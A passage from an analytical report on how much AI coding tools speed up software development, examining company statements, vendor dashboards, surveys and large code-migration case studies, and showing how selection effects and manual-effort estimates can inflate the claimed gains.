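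Readers also can't check the most important part of the argument. METR disclosed that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential details "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a plausible reason for a company with competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to omit. But it also said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on points where informed people might disagree.

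The episode also shows how a company's wording can affect a published figure. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR found a central estimate just below two in the private version of the same report, where one indicator implied 1.97. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a figure above two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement seems to have been too modest, the opposite of what one would expect from a company advertising its tools.

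In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that a doubling in the pace of progress implies a very large gain for each researcher, even though it looks small next to 45 times the code. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Cotra reasons that models improve through both better methods and more computing power for training. If only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers must be working at the square of that rate, or four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because the easiest discoveries come first and each new one takes more work. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about twelve times.

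This argument is useful mainly as a warning against reading the doubling as a doubling of each person's output. The size of the gain is much less certain, because it depends on assumed exponents. Kwa uses a slightly different formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which output depends on labour to the power of 0.55. With that exponent, the range of four to nine becomes about 3.5 to 7.4. If the true acceleration is 1.4 instead of 2, every later number is smaller too. The staff estimate of twelve is at the top of the range from the 45-fold code figure, and it has the same problem as every other self-estimate.

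### OpenAI's agents and the tasks they finish

OpenAI's main measure is of its agents' work rather than its engineers'. *The jagged frontier*, its second report on research acceleration, published in November 2026, estimated how often the agents complete researchers' tasks without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for checking on training runs to 25% for code that runs the company's finished models.

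Part of the improvement may come from the researchers learning which tasks to hand over. The mix of tasks also changed over the period. An agent can look more capable because its users have stopped giving it tasks it is likely to fail.

More importantly, a success rate of 46% does not mean a time saving of 46%. Someone has to describe each task and check the result, including the results that turn out to be wrong. If a task takes *T* hours by hand, the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and a person spends *h* hours on instructions and checking, the average time saving is

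$$p - \frac{h}{T}.$$

This assumes that the person catches every failure and then does the task by hand from the beginning. The table applies it to three-hour tasks at three of OpenAI's success rates.

| Success rate | 15 minutes of instructions and checking | 45 minutes | 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (code that runs finished models) | 17% saved | 0% | 25% lost |
| 46% (all two-to-four-hour tasks) | 38% saved | 21% saved | 4% lost |
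| 79% (checking on training runs) | 71% saved | 54% saved | 29% saved |

The same agent can therefore save most of the time on one kind of work and waste time on another. Real results could be better than those in the table, because a failed attempt may contain useful code and a short correction can often fix it. In its September report, OpenAI found that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Results could also be worse, because a fault that nobody notices wastes time later.

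Even the right-hand column covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. If those tasks fill a quarter of the week and delegating them saves 21% of that time, the saving on the whole week is about 5%. Checking on a training run may also count as several hours of human work, even though a person would only have glanced at a screen now and then.

OpenAI also reports how much its researchers use agents. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and by October the figure was $2,400. Udinmwen puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. These sums overstate OpenAI's expense, because running an agent costs it less than it charges customers, but few other employers could afford to let their staff use AI on this scale. The company that ordered its engineers to double their output spent $856 per developer on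 Claude Code in the whole of April 2026.

The agents' combined running time rose as well, from 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday in August to 5.7 per researcher in October. This total includes time spent on failed attempts, and researchers told OpenAI that agents had poor research judgement and produced "AI slop", so the October figure does not mean that each researcher has the help of nearly six colleagues. OpenAI describes its figures on code volume as easy to gather but hard to interpret. Its researchers also run more experiments than ever, but the company has much more computing power for them than it had in 2025.

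OpenAI came closer to measuring the value of agents when it asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to the best ones. The median answer was 40%. If people would be equally happy with either option at that level, 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, so each person produces about 1.7 times as much value. The answer is a guess about a situation nobody has faced, but the implied gain is far below what the running time or Anthropic's code counts might suggest.

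OpenAI also reports a small piece of evidence that doesn't rely on anyone's estimate. Several of its teams held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical support also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. The staff who used to answer them have presumably gained time, but OpenAI doesn't say how much.

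## Hours saved per week: surveys and dashboard data from many firms

The figures managers see most often come from companies that sell tools for measuring engineering teams. One of these companies, DX, combines surveys of its customers' developers with telemetry from their coding systems. DX reports that developers save 3.9 hours a week with AI, and that daily AI users merge about 60% more pull requests than non-users.

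The 60% comes from DX's *AI-assisted engineering*, a quarterly report from November 2025 that covers July to mid-October. Among more than 51,000 developers, daily users merged a median of 2.3 pull requests a week, while those who didn't use AI or had no access to it merged 1.4. DX describes the non-users as a small group, since 91% of the developers in its adoption data used AI.

The 3.9-hour figure comes from the next edition, which covers close to 500 companies from 17 October 2025 to 1 February 2026. Developers chose their answer from a fixed list, according to Reock in *AI-assisted engineering*. Brian Houck, who led Microsoft's EngThrive paper and now works at DX, sums up the question in DX's *AI in engineering* as "how much time is AI saving you?" METR's first trial showed that developers can be wrong even about whether AI saves them time.

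The newest full edition, from July 2026, covers more than 500 organisations. In *State of AI Impact in Engineering*, Reock reports a saving of over six hours a week, describing it as the average in one place and as the figure for heavy users in another. DX's *AI accelerates output not innovation* later reported a saving of 6.1 hours for the second quarter of 2026, up from 3 in the third quarter of 2025. But DX had originally reported 3.6 hours for almost the same months of 2025. The newer figures may be medians and the older ones averages, so comparing editions is a risky way to measure growth.

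### Why the hours and the pull requests don't match

A saving of 3.9 hours is just under 10% of a 40-hour week. Developers who spent that time on their usual mix of work would produce about 11% more. Daily users report saving 4.72 hours, which would mean about 13% more, still far below 60%.

In theory, both numbers could still be right, because pull requests depend mainly on coding. DX puts coding at about 16% of a developer's day, or 6.4 hours a week. A developer who got 60% more done in that time would save 3.8 hours, almost exactly what DX's developers report.

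This explanation fails when daily users of AI are compared with monthly users. Monthly users merge 1.6 pull requests a week, so on the same assumptions they spend four hours on each one, and would need longer without AI. Daily users merge 2.4 a week. The extra 0.8 would have taken at least 3.2 hours without AI, so daily users should report saving at least 3.2 hours a week more than monthly users, but they report saving only 1.1 hours more. Either the reported hours are badly wrong, or most of the gap in pull requests has causes other than AI.

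Selection is the most likely cause of the gap. Developers who write code every day have more reason to open a coding assistant daily than those who spend the week planning and mentoring. Suppose five active developers at a firm each merge 2.2 pull requests a week and five others each merge 1.5. Only the active five adopt AI, and it raises their output by 10%, to 2.42 each. The firm's dashboard then shows AI users merging 61% more than non-users, but the firm's weekly total has risen only 6%, from 18.5 to 19.6.

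At the company with the doubling mandate, early adopters were already far more productive before they started using AI. In DX's *AI productivity gains*, chief executive Abi Noda warns that AI users look better in comparisons with non-users because they were often the people who already coded most. In DX's *Does tenure change how developers benefit from AI tools?* (2025), an analysis of 16,301 developers at large companies, moderate users merged about as many pull requests as non-users, and only daily users merged far more. DX concludes that AI helps once it becomes a daily habit, but we would also expect this result if AI did little and daily users were mostly the people who code every day.

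The reported hours also raise doubts because they hardly vary with how much people use AI. Developers with no recorded use of a company AI tool still said they saved 3.34 hours a week. DX infers that they use private accounts, which is plausible, since they also said AI wrote 22% of their merged code. Monthly users reported saving 3.63 hours a week. To match that figure, someone who used AI on only two days in four weeks would have to save more than seven hours on each of those days. So either the telemetry misses a lot of AI use, which would make DX's categories of users unreliable, or people give similar answers however much they use it.

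### Following the same firms for 16 months

DX has also compared firms with their own past, which removes the effect of lasting differences between developers. *New data* covers more than 400 organisations from November 2024 to February 2026. Their use of AI tools rose by 65% on average, but the median rise in pull requests was only 7.76%. A few firms gained much more, which raised the mean to 13.1%. The gain at the 90th percentile was about 44%.

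DX included only firms with more than 100 engineers where over 75% of developers used AI each month, and it excluded firms that had gone through a merger or stock-market listing. According to Reock in *AI productivity gains are 10%, not 10x*, it also excluded teams that set pull-request targets for individual engineers. This makes it less likely that engineers inflated their pull-request counts to meet a quota.

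In the imaginary firm with ten developers, this method would correctly give 6%. The active five merged more than their colleagues both before and after the firm introduced AI, so this difference cancels out.

However, 8% probably understates how much AI raises the output of someone who starts using it. Many developers already had AI in November 2024, and a firm's average includes everyone whose habits didn't change. Suppose the 65% rise took AI users from 50% to 82.5% of a firm's developers. If only the new users' output changed, an 8% rise for the firm would mean each of them produced about 24% more. The design also lacks a comparison group of firms without AI, so layoffs or a faster testing system could have raised or lowered the figure.

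Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* describes a study with such a comparison group. Atlassian matched repositories that had adopted its coding agent, Rovo Dev, with similar ones that had not, and compared how each group changed. The adopters merged 19% more pull requests a month. This figure may be too high, because Atlassian sells the agent and a team might adopt it just as a busy project begins, but it is still less than a third of DX's 60%.

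DX's figures for time saved and output are roughly consistent, although DX says that the hours developers report saving are not translating proportionally into output. The average reported saving rose from about two hours a week in late 2024 to 3.9 in the winter of 2025–26. If developers saved those additional 1.9 hours and spread them evenly over all their work, output in a 40-hour week would have risen by about 5% (38/36.1). Pull requests at the median firm rose by slightly more, 8%. Both numbers are rough, so the match doesn't prove that developers' answers are accurate, but the small rise in pull requests is no reason to think the answers are too high.

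The newer figures are less consistent with each other. Between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the reported saving rose from 3 to 6.1 hours a week, which would mean about 9% more output. But DX's measure of throughput rose by 37%, from 1.42 to 1.94 pull requests a week. The measure gives more weight to complex changes, and the average pull request grew from 42 to 72 lines over the same period, so longer AI-written code may have inflated the throughput figure. Developers may also have spent more of the week coding. By autumn, DX's *AI in engineering* newsletter was reporting that throughput had risen 75.5% in a year.

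It is getting harder to tell how much of this growth AI caused. Reock writes that DX no longer has a control group because more than 90% of developers use AI. Houck considers the question of cause largely settled and cites the Microsoft study by Heilman and colleagues. But Heilman and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have had easier tasks in the weeks they used AI heavily, which could explain part of the result.

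### The British government's 56 minutes a day

Employers who don't sell measurement tools often rely on the same kind of question. The Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistant trial* (2025) covers a trial that ran from November 2024 to February 2025 in more than 50 British public bodies. Staff activated 1,273 licences, 1,100 of them for GitHub Copilot and the rest for Google's Gemini Code Assist. In a survey, users said they saved an average of 56 minutes per working day. That is 4.7 hours a week, or about 13% of a 37-hour week, and almost the same as DX's daily users reported a year later.

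The trial had no group working without AI. Participants chose a number between 0 and 120 minutes, in steps of ten, so nobody could report losing time by using the assistant. If half the staff had saved 40 minutes and the other half had lost 40, the true average would be zero, but the survey average would be 20 minutes.

The 56 minutes is also an average over 424 survey responses, about a third of the number of activated licences. People who found the assistant useful were probably more likely to answer. If everyone else saved nothing, the average would fall to 19 minutes. Usage data also suggest a lower average, since only 418 of the 1,100 people who had activated Copilot used it on an average day. If people saved 56 minutes on the days they used it and nothing on other days, the average across all 1,100 was about 21 minutes.

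Respondents attributed 24 of the 56 minutes to writing code or analysis, 21 to reviewing it and 10 to learning. They accepted only 15.8% of the lines that Copilot suggested, and only 39% of users said they had committed code from an assistant. An assistant can save time without contributing code, for example by answering a question that would have needed a long search, and 67% of respondents said they spent less time searching. Still, the low acceptance and commit figures suggest that 24 minutes is an overestimate.

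The Government Digital Service acknowledges that respondents may have been too optimistic or counted the same saving under two tasks. DSIT, the science and technology ministry, left out that caution in its announcement, *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year*. The 28-day figure is a guess about one day's saving multiplied by the number of days in a working year.

Respondents to other surveys from about the same time reported much larger gains. Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues surveyed 57 people at a technology company in May 2025 for *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), and 44 reported productivity gains of at least 25%. In Atlassian's *AI adoption is rising, but friction persists* (2025), a survey of 3,500 developers and managers, 68% said AI saved them more than ten hours a week.

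| Survey | Period | Answer | Share of the working week saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DX | July–October 2025 | 3.6 hours a week on average | 9% |
| Government Digital Service | November 2024–February 2025 | 56 minutes a day on average | 13% |
| Vukovic and colleagues | May 2025 | 44 of 57 gained at least 25% | at least 20% for those 44 |
| Atlassian | 2025 | 68% saved more than 10 hours a week | more than 25% for that 68% |

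The tools changed between early and late 2025, but probably not enough to explain this spread. The surveys also asked different people different questions. Atlassian asked about AI's effect on the entire working week, not just on coding, and its sample included managers. Vukovic and colleagues asked for a percentage, and people who say they are 25% more productive may be thinking only of the tasks they use AI for. A manager who compares her staff's answers with an outside benchmark should therefore use exactly the same question.

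### Jellyfish and DORA

Jellyfish, a competitor of DX, measures how long pull requests take instead of asking developers. Its *AI Use in Engineering Up 260% YoY* (2025) covers 2.16 million pull requests merged by 21,209 engineers at 259 companies from June 2024 to June 2025. In the second quarter of 2025, pull requests by engineers who used Copilot at least three times a week went from first commit to merge 1.16 times as fast as those by engineers who didn't use it, which means they took about 14% less time.

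These are calendar hours, which include nights and time spent waiting for a reviewer. Jellyfish reports that the average fell from 95.5 to 83.8 hours and calls this a saving of 13.7 hours, but the difference is 11.7, so one of the figures must be wrong. It attributes 8.6 of the 13.7 hours to faster coding and 5.1 to faster review. Reviews may have been faster because Copilot helped authors submit cleaner code, or because AI users belonged to teams that were already quicker. The label depends on the author, so a change that a frequent AI user wrote entirely by hand still counts as AI work.

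A larger Jellyfish analysis followed in 2026, covering 20 million pull requests from 1,000 companies. Platform Engineering's *AI benchmarks* (2026) reports that teams with high AI adoption had about twice the throughput, and that gains were largest where a company kept its code in one place and close to zero where it was widely scattered. The larger sample makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't correct for selection. If active teams adopt AI first, the gap will be misleading however many pull requests are included.

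The apparent gain from AI depends heavily on the measure used. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* cites data from a third firm, Faros AI, on more than 10,000 developers. Teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks, and their reviews took 91% longer.

The 2024 report from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, linked every 25-percentage-point rise in AI adoption to a 1.5% fall in delivery throughput and a 7.2% fall in stability, meaning more releases that failed or needed urgent repair, according to Dubach's summary. The 2025 report was more favourable. According to Watts in *State of DevOps 2025*, it found clear productivity gains but also a risk of greater instability. Google Cloud emphasises that organisations with good internal platforms (the shared systems that developers use to build,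 test and release software) got more value from AI. These findings are also correlations, and a well-run company may have both a good platform and developers who use AI well.

### Developers' answers beside their logs

*Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares what developers think has changed with what their code editors record. JetBrains, which makes code editors and its own AI assistant, supplied the data. Of the 62 AI users surveyed, 82.3% said AI had made them more productive, and 56.5% said they spent less time coding. About half had noticed no change in how often they edited their code or switched between tasks.

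The logs cover 800 other people from October 2022 to October 2024. Half of them used JetBrains' assistant every month from April 2024, and the other half never used it. AI users' typing rose by 587 characters a month, compared with 75 for non-users. Their deletions rose by 102 a month, compared with 7.6 for non-users. AI users therefore made about 17 additional deletions for every 100 additional characters, and non-users made about 10. AI users also returned to the editor from other windows more and more often, while non-users did so less often.

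The extra deletions are consistent with developers unknowingly spending part of the time they save on correcting AI code. But the survey and the logs describe different people, so the study can't show that anyone's answer was wrong. The recorded trends also cover all 24 months, including the time before many people had an assistant, and the people counted as non-users may have been using ChatGPT in a browser. Sergeyuk and colleagues, several of whom work at JetBrains, acknowledge that early adopters may simply be more active. Typing is also a poor measure of productivity, since a good assistant should reduce it.

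### What the dashboards are good for

Despite these problems, vendors' data cover firms that researchers seldom reach. Most of the careful studies come from Microsoft, Google or open-source projects, while DX's customers include banks, retailers and healthcare companies. In DX's July 2026 report, throughput at technology companies rose 40% in four quarters, from 1.5 to 2.1 pull requests a week. In traditional industries it rose 24%, from 0.97 to 1.2. A retailer would do better to plan with the 24% figure than with results from Microsoft. DX's sample is still not typical of all firms, because its customers have chosen to pay to measure their developers.

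Vendors also publish quickly. DX released its results for April to June 2026 on 22 July, whereas the trials at Microsoft, Accenture and the electronics manufacturer tested tools that were years old by the time the paper appeared. And because DX repeats the same questions every quarter, a steady bias affects the trend in reported savings less than the level. If developers always overestimate by two hours, a reported rise from three hours to six is still a rise of three. But the bias may not be steady, since the longer people have used AI, the harder they find it to imagine working without it.

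DX sells measurement, so it doesn't need AI to look impressive, and its 8% figure was unwelcome to companies that sell coding tools. But DX's business does benefit when companies believe that AI's benefits are uncertain and need careful tracking.

### Where the saved hours go

Developers spend some of the time they save checking the AI's code. Those whom DX interviewed described a "net-zero" effect, in which reviewing and repairing AI code used up the time they had saved by not writing it. The hours developers report saving are free for other work if they have already subtracted this time, but too high if they haven't.

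Noda suggests developers spread the rest over everything they do, so only about 14% of it goes back into coding. Houck's figures allow a rough check. He says developers merge about 40% more pull requests per hour of coding but only 5% to 15% more in total. If the total rises by 10%, coding time must have fallen by about 21% (1.10/1.40 = 0.79). For someone who spends 14% of a 40-hour week coding, that frees about 1.2 hours. Either the remaining 2.7 of the 3.9 hours are saved on other work, such as searching for information or writing documentation, or they aren't saved at all.

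Developers seem to have moved little of their time from maintenance to new products. DX's customers spent about 57% of their engineering time on new features in late 2025 and 58% in mid-2026. DX treats this as a sign that AI has not freed developers to innovate, but the share could also stay flat if AI sped up work on new features and developers used the saved time to build more of them. The figures also depend on how teams label their tasks.

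Reock thinks meetings, interruptions and slow builds take up many of the saved hours. Houck describes one organisation where cutting unnecessary meetings raised pull requests about twice as much as AI did. Developers may also use some of the time to rest, which no dashboard records as a benefit. But the share of developers who say their work highly energises them stayed between 63% and 65% from the third quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, while the hours they reported saving doubled.

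## Code migrations: claims of years of work saved

Surveys and dashboards count hours and pull requests, but managers also want to know whether whole projects finish sooner. Firms publish complete timelines mainly for migrations, which move existing code to a new version of a language, a different library or another language. If the accounting-software firm moves to a newer version of Java, for example, the invoice button should look and work exactly as before.

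Migrations suit AI unusually well. Developers must make nearly the same edit in thousands of places, often with small variations that rule-based tools handle badly. The old program shows what the new one should do, and automatic tests catch many mistakes within minutes. The work is also tedious, so companies put it off for years.

### Amazon's 4,500 developer-years

In August 2024, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, announced that the company's coding assistant, Amazon Q, had saved 4,500 developer-years on upgrades to Java 17. The assistant cut the typical time to upgrade an application from 50 developer-days to a few hours, according to Jassy's post, which Willison quotes. Amazon had upgraded more than half of its production Java systems in under six months.

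*Amazon Q Developer just reached a $260 million dollar milestone* describes how AWS, Amazon's cloud business, estimated the time saved. AWS counted the dependencies it had migrated (the outside code packages each application relies on) and assumed that each one takes a developer a day or more by hand. Nobody timed comparable manual upgrades.

The claimed saving is consistent with the number of applications migrated. At 230 working days a year, 4,500 developer-years is about 1.04 million days, or 20,700 applications at 50 days each, and AWS says it migrated "tens of thousands". But AWS also says the saving was for "over a thousand developers". Even 2,000 developers work only 1,000 developer-years in six months, so Amazon can't have freed 4,500 years of their time in that period. Most of the figure must be work that they would have done later or not at all. According to The Decoder, Jassy made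 a similar point, that teams often avoid or delay such upgrades in favour of new projects.

Developers shipped 79% of the automatically generated changes without editing them. That figure suggests the assistant did the job well, but it doesn't measure how long people spent checking its work.

The $260 million in the title is the amount saved each year on servers, because applications run faster on Java 17 and need fewer machines. This figure doesn't depend on a guess about manual labour, but a manual upgrade would have brought the same saving. Only the savings from upgrading sooner, or from upgrades that nobody would have done by hand, can be attributed to Amazon Q.

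### Google's halved migration time

Google documented its work in much more detail. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how three developers changed 39 kinds of ID number from 32-bit to 64-bit integers over twelve months. A 32-bit integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647, so a growing system eventually runs out of IDs. To change one kind of ID, developers have to find every place in the code that stores, passes on or tests it.

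Each night, Google's software listed the places that might need changing, and a version of the Gemini model edited the files. The software discarded any edit that didn't build or failed a test. A developer then checked each remaining edit, corrected it if necessary and sent it to the team that owned the code for approval.

Of the 595 changes, AI produced 36% alone, developers corrected AI's work in another 38%, and developers wrote the remaining 26% themselves. Developers therefore edited or wrote almost two thirds of the changes, although AI made 69% of the edits measured in characters.

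The developers estimated that the system had halved the total time compared with earlier manual migrations. Ziftci and colleagues acknowledge that nobody tracked the hours and that the same developers had given feedback on the system during its development. They argue that AI's share of the edits is consistent with the estimate. This is weak support, since the edits left to people were often ones the model had failed to make, which probably took longer per character.

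The halving is more believable than the figure a comparison of calendar times would give. An earlier manual migration of one ID took about two years, whereas the three developers finished 39 in one year, which seems 78 times as fast. But the IDs differ greatly in size. Two of the 39 account for nearly half of all the edited characters, and the smallest needed only 23.

*How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) covers the same project and reports that Google expected the full effort to take hundreds of engineer-years by hand. That is hard to reconcile with a 50% time saving. Three developers supply at most three developer-years in twelve months. Even if reviewers had spent a whole day on each of the 595 changes, the total would be under six years, so a 50% saving would imply less than twelve years by hand. Either the hundreds of years cover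 far more work than these 39 IDs, or the estimate is far too high.

Google counted a migration as a success if AI cut the total time by at least 50%, including the time to find the code, review it and put it into use. This is a better standard than the share of code AI writes. But the developers' estimate of the saving equals the target, which is a reason for some caution because they also helped shape the tool.

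Nikolov and colleagues report a time saving of about 89% on another migration, which replaced an old Java library for handling dates and times. Technical leads estimated this by comparing several AI-assisted changes with their experience of manual work. The estimate applies only to small groups of connected files. Large groups, which need careful ordering and coordination with reviewers, still caused problems.

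In a third project, Google converted 5,359 test files from JUnit 3 to JUnit 4 (two versions of a Java testing library) in three months. Google committed about 87% of the AI-written code unchanged. It limited the number of changes each week because reviewers could not keep up, so a faster model would not have shortened the project.

### Three estimates for the same migration

Airbnb replaced Enzyme, an ageing library for testing web interfaces, with React Testing Library in nearly 3,500 test files. Covey-Brandt reports in *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs* that this took six weeks of engineering time, about 92% less than the year and a half the company had originally estimated for doing it by hand.

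The software took each file through a series of steps and checks. When a check failed, it sent the model the error messages and the latest version of the file for another attempt. The first full run converted 75% of the files in four hours. Engineers then spent four days improving the instructions for typical failures, which raised the share to 97%, and finished the last files by hand in another week. These stages add up to less than two weeks, so most of the six weeks probably went into building the system. A hackathon team had already shown in 2023 that the idea worked, and the six weeks may not include that effort.

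Covey-Brandt doesn't explain how Airbnb arrived at the figure of a year and a half, or how closely people read the files that passed. Reading them matters more than usual in this kind of migration because the code being changed is the tests, and a rewritten test that checks too little will still pass. Airbnb confirmed that the new tests ran about as much of the product's code as the old ones, but a test can run a line of code without checking that the result is correct.

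Asana, which makes project management software, used coding agents for the same migration in 2026. Asana's *We migrated off Enzyme in 2 weeks* (2026) reports that up to four copies of OpenAI's Codex worked day and night on different folders, using a five-sentence prompt. The job took a week and a half of engineering time and $12,000 in computing costs. An engineer checked progress twice a day and reviewed every proposed change, according to OpenAI's *Asana cleared 5 years of engineering work in 2 weeks with Codex* (2026).

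Both companies compare the $12,000 with about $6 million for doing the work by hand, but explanations of the $6 million differ. Asana's English post describes it as the cost of the full job, including better test coverage and the repair of poor tests. Asana's Portuguese version, *Migramos do Enzyme em duas semanas* (2026), calculates it as the cost of three engineers working for five years at $350,000 to $450,000 each per year. Dan Ubilla, who leads Asana's developer productivity group, told Gergely in *We need to talk about migrations with AI* that the team multiplied a generous estimate of the hours per file by the roughly 3,000 remaining files and an engineer's hourly rate, then added some time for removing the last traces of Enzyme.

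The migration was a low-priority job that would probably have taken five years if people had fitted it in between other tasks. Ubilla also said that nobody had planned to work on it continuously for that long. By calling it "5 years of engineering work", OpenAI therefore presented a forecast of calendar time as an amount of labour. Asana had already converted about a quarter of its files, which gave the agents examples to copy.

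Slack had tried to automate the same migration earlier with Claude 2.1 and a rule-based tool. ZenML's *AI-Powered Hybrid Approach for Large-Scale Test Migration* estimates that doing the migration by hand would take over 10,000 hours. The table converts all three estimates into hours per item, assuming 1,800 working hours a year and, for Asana, a cost of $400,000 per engineer.

| Company | Estimate by hand | Amount of code | Hours per item |
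|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | 1.5 years | 3,500 files | 0.8 per file |
| Asana | $6 million | 3,000 files | 9 per file |
| Slack | 10,000 hours | 15,500 test cases | 0.6 per test case |

One file usually contains several test cases, so Slack's estimate per file would be higher than 0.6 hours. Asana's and Airbnb's estimates of the time needed per file differ more than tenfold, even though both companies replaced the same library with the same alternative. Asana's broader clean-up explains part of the gap, and its files may also have been more complicated.

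### How the manual estimate determines the years saved

Claims of this kind come from a simple formula:

$$\text{hours saved} = N \times m - h$$

Here *N* is the number of items, *m* is the estimated time per item by hand and *h* is the time people actually spent. Suppose the accounting firm converts 1,000 files with 100 hours of work and estimates that each file would have taken two hours by hand. The calculated saving is 2,000 − 100 = 1,900 hours, or about one working year. With an estimate of four hours per file, the calculated saving for the same project roughly doubles to 3,900 hours.

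The percentage saved changes much less, rising only from 95% to 97.5%. At Airbnb's figure of 0.8 hours per file, Asana's migration would have taken about 1.3 years by hand and cost roughly $500,000, not $6 million, but finishing it in a week and a half would still have saved about 97% of the time. The evidence that AI greatly shortened this migration is therefore strong, but the number of years saved depends almost entirely on the manual estimate.

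Gergely, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, points out another reason such estimates run high. They use a fixed number of hours per file, but someone converting files by hand gets faster with practice.

The formula also assumes that the company would have done all the work without AI. If the accounting firm would have converted only 200 of its files by hand, at two hours each, AI saved it 300 hours of labour, not 1,900. If it would have converted none, AI saved no labour, and the project took 100 hours that the firm would otherwise have spent on something else. The same assumption applies to the batch of fixes that Anthropic said would have taken a person four years.

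Such work can still be well worth doing. The firm might get security updates again, run fewer servers or spend less time working around old code. But the value then comes from those benefits, as with Amazon's server savings, and not from saved wages, because nobody would have assigned developers to the job.

### From converted code to a finished project

The most ambitious published case of 2026 is the translation of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how agents translated the original 535,496 lines, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. The work cost around $165,000 at list prices, and the team merged the new code after 11 days.

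Separate copies of Claude reviewed every change for faults. Sumner monitored the process, changed the agents' instructions when something went wrong, and merged the code only after it passed all of Bun's existing tests. The tests contain more than a million checks. They are written in a third language, so they worked on both versions without translation. The rewrite still introduced 19 known faults, which the team later fixed.

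Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the work by hand, but adds, "We never would've done that." The alternative was to keep fixing memory errors one at a time. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a version of Claude Fable 5 that was not yet on sale.

The 11 days ended on 14 May, when the code was merged. Bun (2026) dates the stable release to 20 August, 14 weeks later. Users who depend on stable versions therefore waited more than 15 weeks from the start of the project, and the translation took only about a tenth of that time. The release also contained many new features, so the rewrite may not have caused the whole wait.

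Estimates of how long a migration would take by hand can also be too low. Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes a typical manual rewrite as estimated at nine months but taking 18 months or even more than two years, because colleagues keep adding features to the old program that the team must then add to the new one. An estimate based on hours per file leaves out this extra work, which a rewrite that takes days mostly avoids.

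### Failures and the choice of what to publish

Uber tried to use generative AI to move its Java tests from JUnit 4 to JUnit 5, a job similar to Google's. *How Uber Executed A JUnit Migration at Massive Scale* (Mishra and Vejju, 2026) calls the attempt to convert many test files at once with AI "unsuccessful". The engineers instead used OpenRewrite, a tool that applies fixed rules to the structure of the code, and had AI help only with finding the causes of failures. They converted more than 75,000 test classes in four months.

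Uber's result calls into question the comparison that AWS, Airbnb and Asana all make between AI and work by hand, because a company could often use a rule-based tool for part of the job. If such a tool would have handled 80% of the files, AI should be credited only with the time saved on the other 20% and any time saved on writing rules. Google considered rules impractical for its JUnit migration because there were too many special cases, so neither approach is always better.

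Gergely nevertheless lists Uber's project among migrations that AI made practical and attributes it to two engineers and AI. Mishra and Vejju credit the fixed rules, so someone who read only the newsletter would count a failed use of AI as a success.

Other companies reported trouble but kept going. Luciq writes about a period of AI-assisted work on its ten-year-old code: "It was delaying us more than it was helping us." The agent's code worked but broke conventions that only senior engineers knew, so people had to correct each violation and add the convention to the agent's rules. METR's first trial found the same problem with unwritten knowledge in large projects.

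Published successes are much easier to find. Salesforce moved an application it had acquired onto its main platform in four months instead of the expected two years. Google Cloud reports that agents migrated complex YouTube models 6.4 to 8 times as fast as people would have by hand. Many of the companies publishing these accounts have something to gain from them. Amazon, Google and OpenAI sell the tools, Asana wrote its post as part of a partnership with OpenAI, and Airbnb's post ends with an invitation to apply for a job.

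Published cases show what AI can do on a suitable migration, but not what a company should expect from its next one, because nobody knows how many failed attempts went unpublished. Suppose ten companies try an AI migration. Three save 90% of the time, four save 40%, and three abandon the attempt and lose 10%. The average saving is 40%, but if only the three best write about it, readers will see an average of 90%. Companies also choose which projects to try. Ubilla's team picked the Enzyme migration partly to prove that AI could speed up such work.

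### What carries over to new products

A new product has no earlier version to compare it with. Before agents can build an invoice button, someone has to decide what it should do, and customers may later want something else. The tests don't exist yet, and if an agent misinterprets the request, its code and tests can contain the same mistake.

OpenAI had Codex write every line of a new internal application, about a million lines in all, and estimates that this took a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand. The application was more than a demonstration, since it had daily users inside the company and test users outside it. But again nobody measured how long the work would take by hand, and the agents may have written far more lines than people would have needed.

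The migrations are a better guide to the parts of a new product that resemble them, such as converting stored data or adapting the product to a second operating system. They also show what still takes time once code is quick to write. Google's engineers waited for reviewers, and Asana's had to step in most often because of slow and unreliable checks. A new product needs the same reviews and checks, plus decisions about what to build, which is consistent with the small rise in releases among GitHub developers.

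## What the findings imply for the number of programmers employed

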